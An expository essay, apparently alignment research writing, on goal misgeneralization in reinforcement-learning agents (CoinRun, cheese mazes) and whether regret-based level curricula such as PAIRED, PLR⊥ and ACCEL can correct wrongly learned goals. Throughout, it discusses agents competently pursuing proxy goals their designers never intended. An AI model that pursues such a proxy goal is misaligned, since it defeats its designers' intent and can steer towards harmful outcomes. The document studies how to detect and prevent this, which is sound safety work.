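# Whether level curricula can correct wrongly learned goals beyond parametrized environments

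## How an agent learns the wrong goal, and what a level curriculum is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. The designer writes the reward function to express a goal, but quite different goals can call for the same behaviour in every situation that comes up during training. An agent that has learned the wrong goal will therefore look fine until its circumstances change. It may then skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended, a failure that researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. One proposed remedy is a *level curriculum*, an automatic procedure that keeps choosing the training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This has had some success in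 small mazes, but it is an open question whether it can work for agents whose situations cannot be described by a short list of parameters.

The best-known demonstration of the failure uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. The character starts at the far left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, and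 going right was apparently easier to learn.

The agents may instead have learned to go to the end wall, which is a different wrong goal. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and these values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So a single trained system does not necessarily have one consistent wrong goal.

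Raw scores in this game can mislead, because the coin often lies on the agent's path and can be collected without being the goal. In a rerun, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

A little variety in training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Both fixes depended on somebody knowing to vary the coin's position. A level curriculum is attractive because it might find the informative levels even if nobody has identified the wrong goal.

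Goal misgeneralization differs from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with changed image contrast, which corrupts what the agent sees, so it no longer does anything sensible. Their formal test compares how likely the agent's path would be under a policy seeking some reward with how likely it would be under an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward-seeking explanation fits better while the actual reward is low. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a policy that got stuck once its starting point had moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they argued from behaviour instead. They also think the competent failure may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can steer towards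 arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one causes accidents.

The CoinRun reward function was correct, and the misdirected agent scored poorly on it, so a badly written reward was not the problem. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective that its training rewarded, including in new situations. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define it more narrowly, for models that themselves perform optimization, and distinguish it from *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want.

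### A mouse in a maze

The remaining terms are easiest to define in a smaller environment than CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) places a mouse in a 13×13 maze with a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. (In an earlier version by Langosco and colleagues, the cheese was in the top right.) The mouse can try to move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the episode ends when it does so or after 128 steps.

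The mouse's *policy* gives the probability of each move in each state of the maze. Its *return* is the total reward over an episode, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. If the shortest path to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best possible return is $\gamma^{d-1}$. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$ and the cheese is ten steps away, the best possible return is about 0.914.

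A *level* is one maze, with a particular wall layout, starting square and cheese position. The *level space*, written $\Theta$, is the set of all such mazes, with more than $10^{50}$ wall layouts alone. The maze is a *parametrized environment* because a fixed list of parameters determines every level. A *level generator* is the procedure that draws levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote two, both of which turn each free square into a wall with 25% probability. One always puts the cheese in the corner, and the other puts it on any open square. Training draws mostly from the corner generator, with a small share from the other. Used alone, the corner generator would never produce most of the levels in $\Theta$, even though the parameters can describe all of them.

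The *intended goal* is to reach the cheese. The *proxy goal*, a different reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training, is to reach the top-left corner. A *distinguishing level* is one where some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, a mouse can get a perfect proxy score by running to the top left and staying there until time runs out, without ever reaching the cheese. But if walls seal off the cheese, every policy scores zero on the intended goal, and the level carries no information about which goal the mouse has.

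*Regret* is the best achievable return in a level minus the return the agent gets. A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner. If the cheese is instead ten steps away in another direction, the mouse's regret is 0.914. An incompetent mouse that bumps into walls also has high regret, so high regret alone doesn't show whether a mouse has the wrong goal or is incompetent.

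### Random levels and adversarial ones

The usual way to train on many levels is *domain randomization*, which draws levels from one fixed distribution. The method comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like one more variation.

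Training on a fixed distribution of levels can fail to correct a wrong goal when the levels that expose it are rare. Suppose one training level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 in average return, since no return exceeds 1. Training can easily stop that close to the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument.

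Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed *unsupervised environment design*, or UED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In UED, developers supply only an environment with free parameters, and an algorithm chooses the settings instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. The regret-based version is a two-player game in which the agent picks a policy to minimize its regret and an adversary picks a distribution over levels to maximize that regret. The agent seeks the *minimax expected regret* policy, which is the one with the smallest expected regret under its worst level distribution. In practice, the two players adapt to each other throughout training, and the changing sequence of levels this produces is the level curriculum.

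An adversary that minimizes the agent's score can make levels impossible, for example by walling off the cheese, and then the mouse learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues saw this in mazes, where such an adversary is rewarded for making goals unreachable, and again in a simulated one-legged hopper. Once they lifted the limits on the forces the adversary could apply to the hopper, it drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. An adversary that maximizes regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, gains nothing from an impossible level. If nobody can reach the cheese, both returns are zero, and so is the regret.

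Regret is also higher on the easier levels that the agent fails. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mouse that ignores cheese three steps away has a regret of 0.98, compared with 0.83 if the cheese is twenty steps away. The adversary therefore gains most from the simplest level that the mouse still fails, and must find harder ones as the mouse improves. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the appeal of regret in much the same way.

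Computing regret requires knowing the best achievable return. A shortest-path algorithm can compute this return in a small maze, but in most environments it is unknown, so the methods have to estimate it.

### PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL

Dennis and colleagues' own algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second agent to estimate regret. The adversary is a neural network that builds each maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. The agent under training (the protagonist) and a rival (the antagonist) each attempt the finished maze several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The algorithm rewards the adversary and the antagonist for making this gap large, and the protagonist for making it small. An unsolvable maze leaves no gap because both agents fail. On a hand-designed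 labyrinth that no agent had seen in training, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents trained with a score-minimizing adversary and none for domain randomization. But the adversary is hard to train. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that it adapts slowly to changes in the agents. In a car-racing game, they found that it often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

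Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR⊥, drops the level-building network. It modifies an earlier method from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) and keeps a buffer of the levels with the highest estimated regret so far. At each turn the algorithm flips a weighted coin. On one outcome it draws a new level from the ordinary generator, runs the agent on it without training, estimates the regret, and stores the level if the estimate is high enough. On the other it picks a level from the buffer, trains the agent on it and revises the estimate. The agent therefore trains only on levels from the buffer. Jiang and colleagues call it counterintuitive that training on less data should help, but their analysis shows that training on random levels as well pulls the agent towards policies that do well on typical levels, even if they do worse in the worst case. If 10% of training uses random levels and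 returns lie between 0 and 1, their bound allows the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium to exceed the lowest achievable by up to 0.2. PLR⊥ removes this gap from the bound. It can't invent levels, though, so if the generator never moves the cheese, the buffer won't contain any levels where the cheese has moved.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, which extends PLR⊥ by making new levels out of old ones. After training on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the agent on the edited level, again without training, and keeps the level if the estimated regret is high. This relies on regret varying smoothly with the parameters, so that levels similar to a high-regret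 level tend to have high regret too. Where that holds, editing one useful level can produce many others that random sampling would rarely find. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built up complicated mazes, and its agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar test mazes, while PLR⊥'s agents solved under 80%. The edits in those experiments could also move the goal, which matters for correcting wrong goals because an editor that only rearranges walls would always leave the cheese in the corner.

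PLR⊥ and ACCEL both depend on regret estimates that can be wrong. One estimator that Jiang and colleagues propose treats the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as the best possible return. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in a level, its highest return there is zero. The estimated regret is then also zero, and the algorithm may discard the level that would have exposed the wrong goal. Regret is hard to estimate even in ordinary capability training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow.

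Nobody designed these methods to correct goals. Dennis and colleagues wanted agents that could handle unfamiliar environments, and they mentioned only in closing that UED might catch troublesome cases before deployment. Later work promoted it as a way to learn from fewer samples and make capabilities more robust, and Mead and colleagues still describe the aim as better generalization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied it to wrong goals in 2025. They reasoned that if a mouse ignores the cheese, a regret-maximizing adversary can keep moving the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it no longer earns reward.

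## Check whether the level generator can separate the goal from its proxy

If the environment only lets an adversary build mazes with the cheese in the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner always earns full reward, and the adversary cannot penalize it. So before training with a level curriculum, it is worth checking whether the level generator can produce levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide the definitions and two theorems that make this check precise.

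### Which levels separate two goals

Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$, and $G^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's regret. For a distribution $\Lambda$ over levels, $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ are the averages over levels drawn from $\Lambda$. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing*, for some $C \geq 0$, if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal.

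When the cheese is in the corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, 20 steps from the mouse, the best possible return is $0.999^{19} \approx 0.981$ with $\gamma = 0.999$, the value Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in their experiments. A mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for every $C$ below 0.981. The level would still be distinguishing if walls sealed off the corner, because no policy could earn proxy reward and every policy, including those that avoid the cheese, would be optimal for the proxy.

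The definition requires only that at least one of the policies optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Another of these policies might still pick up the cheese, and training in that level would not discourage it. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing". The definition also doesn't consider whether a cheese-seeking mouse would do badly on the proxy, because training doesn't reward the proxy.

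The size of $C$ matters in richer tasks. In another of their environments, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening chests earns reward, but under the proxy goal collecting keys counts too. A mouse with this proxy goal takes detours to pick up keys it doesn't need, but it usually opens the chests eventually. A 30-step detour multiplies the value of every later chest by $0.999^{30} \approx 0.97$. Unless the mouse runs out of time, it loses only a few percent of the reward, so the level is $C$-distinguishing only for a small $C$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore classify these levels only approximately, by counting keys and chests.

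The last definition describes the change from training to deployment. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and all the others are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1, because the agent then rarely meets a level that exposes the wrong goal until it is deployed.

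### Why training on a fixed distribution can leave the wrong goal in place

Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so the theorems concern policies within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Theorem 1 is about domain randomization, which maximizes average return. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training but is optimal for the proxy in deployment. Its deployment return on the intended goal is then more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

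The proof constructs such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole level, so a policy can behave differently in each level.

1. In every $C$-distinguishing level, let the policy behave like a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$ on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that there is one. In all other levels, let it follow any proxy-optimal policy.
2. In training, the policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy there is optimal for the intended goal too. On the remaining share $\alpha$ it loses at most 1, since returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$.
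3. In deployment, the policy loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is more than $\beta C$.

Suppose, for example, that the cheese is away from the corner in one training level out of a hundred, always 20 steps from the mouse, and that training stops within 0.02 of the optimum. Then $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses $0.01 \times 0.981 \approx 0.0098$ on average, which is within the tolerance, so it passes. It would keep passing until slightly more than 2% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. If the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment, the same mouse loses 0.981 per level.

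Theorem 1 shows only that training could end at such a policy. Many other policies are within the tolerance, including the one that always fetches the cheese. Which one an agent learns depends on the inductive biases of its network and training algorithm, which the theorem doesn't model.

### What minimax regret guarantees

Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. An approximate minimax-regret policy is one whose expected regret, under the worst distribution over $\Theta$, is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable value. According to the theorem, every such policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on the intended goal in deployment. The proof is a short chain:

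$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \;\leq\; \max_{\Lambda \in \Delta(\Theta)} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \;\leq\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda \in \Delta(\Theta)} G^R(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon$$

$\Delta(\Theta)$ is the set of all distributions over the level space. The first inequality holds because this set contains the deployment distribution, so regret in deployment can't exceed the worst case. The second follows from the definition of an approximate minimax-regret policy. The final equality holds because the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, since a mouse that sees the whole maze can take a shortest path to the cheese in every level. Because one policy can be optimal in all levels at once, average regret on a distribution is the shortfall from the best average return on it, so a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ means a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

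The corner-seeking mouse passed the previous test because levels with moved cheese were rare. It fails this one because the adversary can put all its weight on those levels, which raises the mouse's worst-case regret to 0.981, above the tolerance of 0.02. The bound in Theorem 2 doesn't contain $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every distribution over $\Theta$ must be an approximate minimax-regret policy. Other training methods might find such a policy, but protection against every shift within the level space requires one.

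The guarantee covers only the mouse's return, though, not its reason for going to the cheese. With these numbers, a mouse could visit the corner first and reach the cheese at step 40 instead of step 20. Its regret would be $0.999^{19} - 0.999^{39} \approx 0.019$, which is within the tolerance.

A small regret can also hide serious harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that measuring performance relative to the optimum can't distinguish disappointing outcomes from disastrous ones. They propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. By that standard, a corner-seeking mouse is useless but harmless, because without a mouse nobody would get the cheese either. By contrast, if a return of 0 stood for a catastrophe and 1 for the best outcome, a policy could cause the catastrophe in 2% of episodes and still be within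 0.02 of optimal. They cite the minimax-regret result only to note that it measures performance by regret, and they neither dispute nor extend the theorems. Still, their objection is a good reason to choose $\varepsilon$ with the stakes in mind.

### The guarantee stops at the edge of the level space

The first inequality in the proof of Theorem 2 is justified only if the deployment distribution is a distribution over $\Theta$, so the theorem gives no bound for an agent deployed in levels that the parameters can't describe. The general guarantee for unsupervised environment design has the same limit. Mead and colleagues write that if the reward meets certain conditions and the agent and adversary reach equilibrium, the agent must be able to solve all solvable levels. But the game they define is played over $\Theta$, so the guarantee covers only the solvable levels in $\Theta$.

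The definitions imply a stronger limit, although it is not one of the published theorems. Suppose that every level in $\Theta$ is non-distinguishing.

1. Take any policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in every level of $\Theta$.
2. Since every level is non-distinguishing, $\tilde\pi$ is also optimal for the intended goal in every level. Its regret is therefore zero in each level, and so it is zero under every distribution over $\Theta$.
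3. Regret is never negative, so no policy can have a lower worst-case regret. Hence $\tilde\pi$ is itself a minimax-regret policy.

In the maze, this happens when the parameters cover the walls and the mouse's starting square but fix the cheese in the corner. The corner-seeking mouse then has a worst-case regret of 0 and passes, as it did under domain randomization. Theorem 2 is still true, because this mouse is optimal on every distribution over the restricted level space, but the theorem no longer excludes the policy it was supposed to exclude.

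Better training can't fix this, because the derivation already assumes a perfect adversary, exact regret and zero tolerance. In the formal setting, a policy isn't defined outside $\Theta$. A neural network will still output a move in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, but the training objective doesn't favor moves toward the cheese there.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the ability to train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, although nobody needs to know those levels or the proxy goal in advance. They expect simulators and learned models of environments to make a very wide range of situations available. They concede that other assumptions may be necessary if none of the levels accessible before deployment are distinguishing, and they point to work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert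 for help.

### Three questions about a level generator

A distinguishing level can be missing from training for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

A level generator's parameters can be unable to express a level that separates the goal from its proxy, even when the goal object can move. An earlier maze by Langosco and colleagues, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe in their appendix, is an example. In training, the mouse's target was a yellow diamond, and the intended goal was to reach the diamond shape. When the agents were tested with a red diamond and a yellow diagonal line, they tended to go to the yellow line. Moving the walls, the mouse or the yellow diamond could never have revealed this preference, because the only target was always both yellow and a diamond. The level space would have needed another parameter, such as the target's colour, or a second object.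 If the parameters can't express a distinguishing level, no choice of values will help, and somebody has to widen the environment itself.

Used alone, the corner generator never draws a level with the cheese elsewhere, so PLR⊥, which only replays drawn levels, does no better than if the parameters had fixed the cheese in the corner. If instead one level in 100,000 has the cheese elsewhere, a million draws will contain about ten such levels on average, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. A curriculum can in principle store those few levels and replay them many times, provided it detects their high regret.

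Whether ACCEL can produce a distinguishing level by editing depends on which edits it can make. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square, but not move the cheese. These edits can turn one moved-cheese level into many similar ones, but they can't produce the first one. In additional experiments, they tried an edit that moves the cheese to a random place with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise puts it in the corner. When $\alpha = 0$, this edit can't produce a distinguishing level either. They also tried an edit that always randomizes the cheese's position. With that edit, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even when the generator drew no distinguishing levels.

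However, the adversary doesn't discover that the cheese's position is relevant, because whoever writes an edit that moves the cheese has already decided that its position should vary. The adversary still has to discover which positions expose the agent, and it may find combinations of walls and cheese that the designer wouldn't have thought of.

Drawing and editing together determine which levels the curriculum can reach, and this set may be much smaller than $\Theta$. The zero-regret derivation also applies to this smaller set. If every reachable level is non-distinguishing, the curriculum can't penalize a proxy-optimal policy, even if the parameters could express many distinguishing levels.

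Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 2 for imperfect adversaries that leads to the same conclusion. If the adversary always finds a level distribution whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the policy is within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of optimal. A small $\eta$ therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly. But suppose the adversary can reach only corner levels, while the worst level in $\Theta$ has the cheese 20 steps away. Against a corner-seeking mouse, the adversary finds a regret of 0 when the true maximum is 0.981. So $\eta$ is at least 0.981, and the bound holds even if the mouse gets no reward on the worst level.

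These questions are easy to answer for the cheese maze because the proxy is known. When the proxy is unknown, checking a generator means guessing what the agent might have learned instead of the intended goal, because a level is distinguishing only relative to a particular proxy. This makes level curricula somewhat less appealing, since they were supposed to work without anyone identifying the wrong goal. A very broad generator may still separate the intended goal from proxies that nobody has thought of, but this is hard to verify.

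The designer can partly check this by drawing levels from the generator and applying the available edits. For each candidate proxy, the designer then looks for the policy that does worst on the intended goal while still being optimal for the proxy. Any other proxy-optimal policy could hide the difference between the goals, as when a corner-seeking mouse happens to pass the cheese in a few sampled mazes. If even the worst policy has no regret on the intended goal in any sampled level, the generator probably can't separate the two goals, or does so too rarely for the sample to show it.

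To find possible proxies, the designer can list the features that accompany reward in every level, such as the target's location, colour and shape, and check whether any parameter can vary each one independently. A generator may separate the goal from one proxy but not from another. For example, moving the yellow diamond around separates it from the corner but does not separate its colour from its shape.

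### The reward must be right where the goals differ

A distinguishing level is useful only if its reward favours the intended goal. Both theorems assume this because they define regret using the intended goal. This is easy to arrange in a maze, where the program has the cheese's location. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and note that in practice reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. The problem is greater when a learned model or a person has to supply the reward.

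In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a model learns the reward from data, a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions for which the model can have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. The main cause is that optimization changes the agent's behaviour, which takes it into situations that were uncommon in the data. They find similar problems even with techniques that keep the policy close to its starting point, which are common in training language models on human feedback.

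A level curriculum adds another shift, because the levels change as well as the agent's behaviour. Suppose a reward model learned from mazes in which 99% of levels had the cheese in the corner, and it learned to reward reaching the corner. In the other 1%, it gives a score of 1 for the corner and 0 for the cheese. If scores lie between 0 and 1, its average error is still at most 0.01, so it appears very accurate. But if a mouse in training correctly goes to the cheese in a moved-cheese level with the corner 20 steps away, the reward model assigns it a regret of 0.981. The adversary will keep choosing such levels, and each one will train the mouse to go to the corner. The curriculum can therefore teach the wrong goal more effectively than random levels would, because it concentrates training on the reward model's mistakes.

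The designer therefore needs to check the reward function on the distinguishing levels themselves, which usually have the least data, rather than judge it by its average error rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the intended goal as uncertain in these levels and encourage safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

### The agent must be able to tell levels apart

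The proof of Theorem 2 also relies on the agent seeing the whole level. The mouse in the experiments does, because it observes a grid showing every wall, the cheese and its own position. With less information, there may be no single policy that does well in all levels, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is no longer zero.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Finding it earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1. An agent that always goes left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. Choosing at random minimizes the worst-case regret, giving an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes. This regret is *irreducible*, meaning that more training can't remove it.

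If the levels also include ordinary mazes in which the agent can see everything and reaching the goal earns 0.9, the agent's regret in those mazes cannot exceed 0.9. A regret-maximizing adversary will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. It matters for wrong goals because an agent could ignore the goal in every ordinary maze and still follow a minimax-regret policy.

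Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this with a modified theorem, which guarantees that the policy's return is within $\varepsilon + g$ of the best return possible with the agent's limited observations. The extra term $g$, the *irreducible regret gap*, is the lowest achievable worst-case regret over the whole level space minus the lowest achievable regret on the deployment distribution. If the agent is deployed only in the ordinary mazes, these regrets are 1 and 0, so $g = 1$. The total reward available in those mazes is only 0.9, so even a policy that earns no reward satisfies the theorem's bound.

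Missing information doesn't always have this effect. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that the agent incurs irreducible regret only when the situations it can't tell apart call for conflicting actions. A mouse that can't see some of the walls incurs no such regret if the same move is best either way, but it does if it can't see whether the cheese is in the corner or at the opposite end of the maze. So the agent particularly needs to observe the features that separate the intended goal from the proxy.

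As a remedy, Beukman and colleagues propose solving the minimax-regret game in stages. The agent first learns a minimax-regret policy. The algorithm then fixes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that can occur in the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels from the game, and lets the adversary choose from the rest. It repeats this until the adversary has covered every level. In the example, the agent first learns to guess in the T-mazes and then moves on to the ordinary mazes. Each stage leaves regret unchanged on the levels already removed and never raises the worst-case regret on those that remain.

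This only works if the agent can distinguish the new levels from the old ones. Wherever its observations are the same, it has to keep behaving as before, even if that works poorly in the new level. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible in practice to continue until the adversary has sampled every level, and they describe their algorithm as a proof of concept.

Hidden information causes another problem, because a curriculum changes how often situations occur. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), Jiang, Dennis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy. Ice is hard to spot and makes driving difficult, so a curriculum will include a lot of it. The car may then learn to assume that ice is common and drive slowly even in good weather. They call this change in frequency *curriculum-induced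 covariate shift* and show that it doesn't affect the best policy if the agent's observations so far completely determine the level and the curriculum covers every level that occurs in deployment.

The cheese maze satisfies the first condition, but a version in which the mouse could only see nearby squares would not. In that version, a curriculum that kept moving the cheese away from the corner would teach the mouse to search elsewhere first. If the cheese were usually in the corner after deployment, the mouse would waste time, and an observer might mistake its habit for a new wrong goal.

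The simplest correction is to take the hidden parameter away from the adversary and sample it at its natural frequency. Here, that would put the cheese nearly always in the corner again, removing the variation that was supposed to expose the wrong goal. Jiang and colleagues propose SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which avoids this trade-off. The adversary still chooses the levels, but the algorithm replaces the outcome of each action with one simulated from a state that is plausible given the agent's observations and the natural frequencies. The agent therefore practises in unusual levels without learning that they are common. The designer needs to know or estimate how often each situation occurs in deployment, and needs a simulator that can be reset to any state.

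## Run the curriculum and read the results: the maze experiments

The guarantee for minimax regret assumes an adversary that finds the worst levels in the whole level space. PLR⊥ and ACCEL don't meet this assumption because they search a limited buffer of levels and usually have to estimate regret. To test how much protection they give in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze environments, made the distinguishing levels increasingly rare, and compared both methods with domain randomization.

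### The set-up

The first environment is the maze with cheese in the corner. The second, *cheese on a dish*, adds a dish to the maze. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In ordinary training levels the cheese lies on the dish, wherever the dish is. In distinguishing levels the two are usually apart. Reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish when they are apart misses the cheese. The third environment is *keys and chests*, where opening a chest uses up a key and only chests earn reward. Keys are scarce in most training levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that collects every key it can find does well. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

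Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels the generator draws. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests, and repeated each configuration eight times in the corner maze, three times with the dish and five times with keys and chests. They measured the agents' average return on 256 distinguishing levels. Walls seal off the cheese in about 7% of the corner maze's test levels, so even a perfect agent would fail some of them. The scores of agents trained with $\alpha = 1$ are a better guide to the highest score to expect.

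In the two cheese environments, a run consists of about 6,100 rounds of training, each with 256 mazes in parallel. If domain randomization draws a fresh maze every time, the agent sees about 1.6 million mazes. At $\alpha = 0.00001$, among the smallest shares, only about 16 of them come from the distinguishing generator.

PLR⊥ and ACCEL each used a buffer of 4,096 levels and one of two regret estimates. The first, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call *max-latest*, uses only returns that agents have actually obtained:

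$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta) = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\hat V_{\max}(\theta)$ is the highest return of any episode so far in level $\theta$, and $\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$ is the current policy's average return there. The second estimate, *oracle-latest*, replaces $\hat V_{\max}(\theta)$ with the true optimal return, which a solver computes from the maze. It stands in for a better estimator than most environments have.

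### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

Under domain randomization, agents learned the intended goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests only when about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. With the dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% was enough in CoinRun but hadn't tried smaller shares. These thresholds differ by a factor of ten between rather similar mazes, so they don't suggest a safe share for a new environment.

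The curricula generally worked with much rarer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them worked at a 1% share, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact optimum worked at every positive share tested in all three environments. By the arithmetic above, roughly 16 mazes out of 1.6 million were enough to correct the goal, because ACCEL kept them in its buffer and made variations on them. PLR⊥ doesn't make variations, and with the max-latest estimate it was generally the least robust curriculum.

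Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tracked which levels the adversaries chose. With one exception, in keys and chests, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator drew them. This supports the explanation that the curricula worked by concentrating training on levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. But the adversaries chose fewer distinguishing levels as $\alpha$ fell, and every method failed when $\alpha$ was low enough. This departs from the theorem, whose bound doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

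The comparison isn't quite even on computing time. All agents trained on the same number of steps, but a curriculum also has to run the agent on levels to score them. In the two cheese environments, this raised the time for a run on one graphics processor from about 40 minutes to about 80. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore gave domain randomization 1.5 billion steps with the dish, more than seven times the usual amount. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the extra training gradually corrected the agents. At lower values of $\alpha$, it brought diminishing returns, and the agents still did worse than agents trained with most curricula for 200 million steps. So computing time doesn't fully explain the curricula's advantage, at least in this environment.

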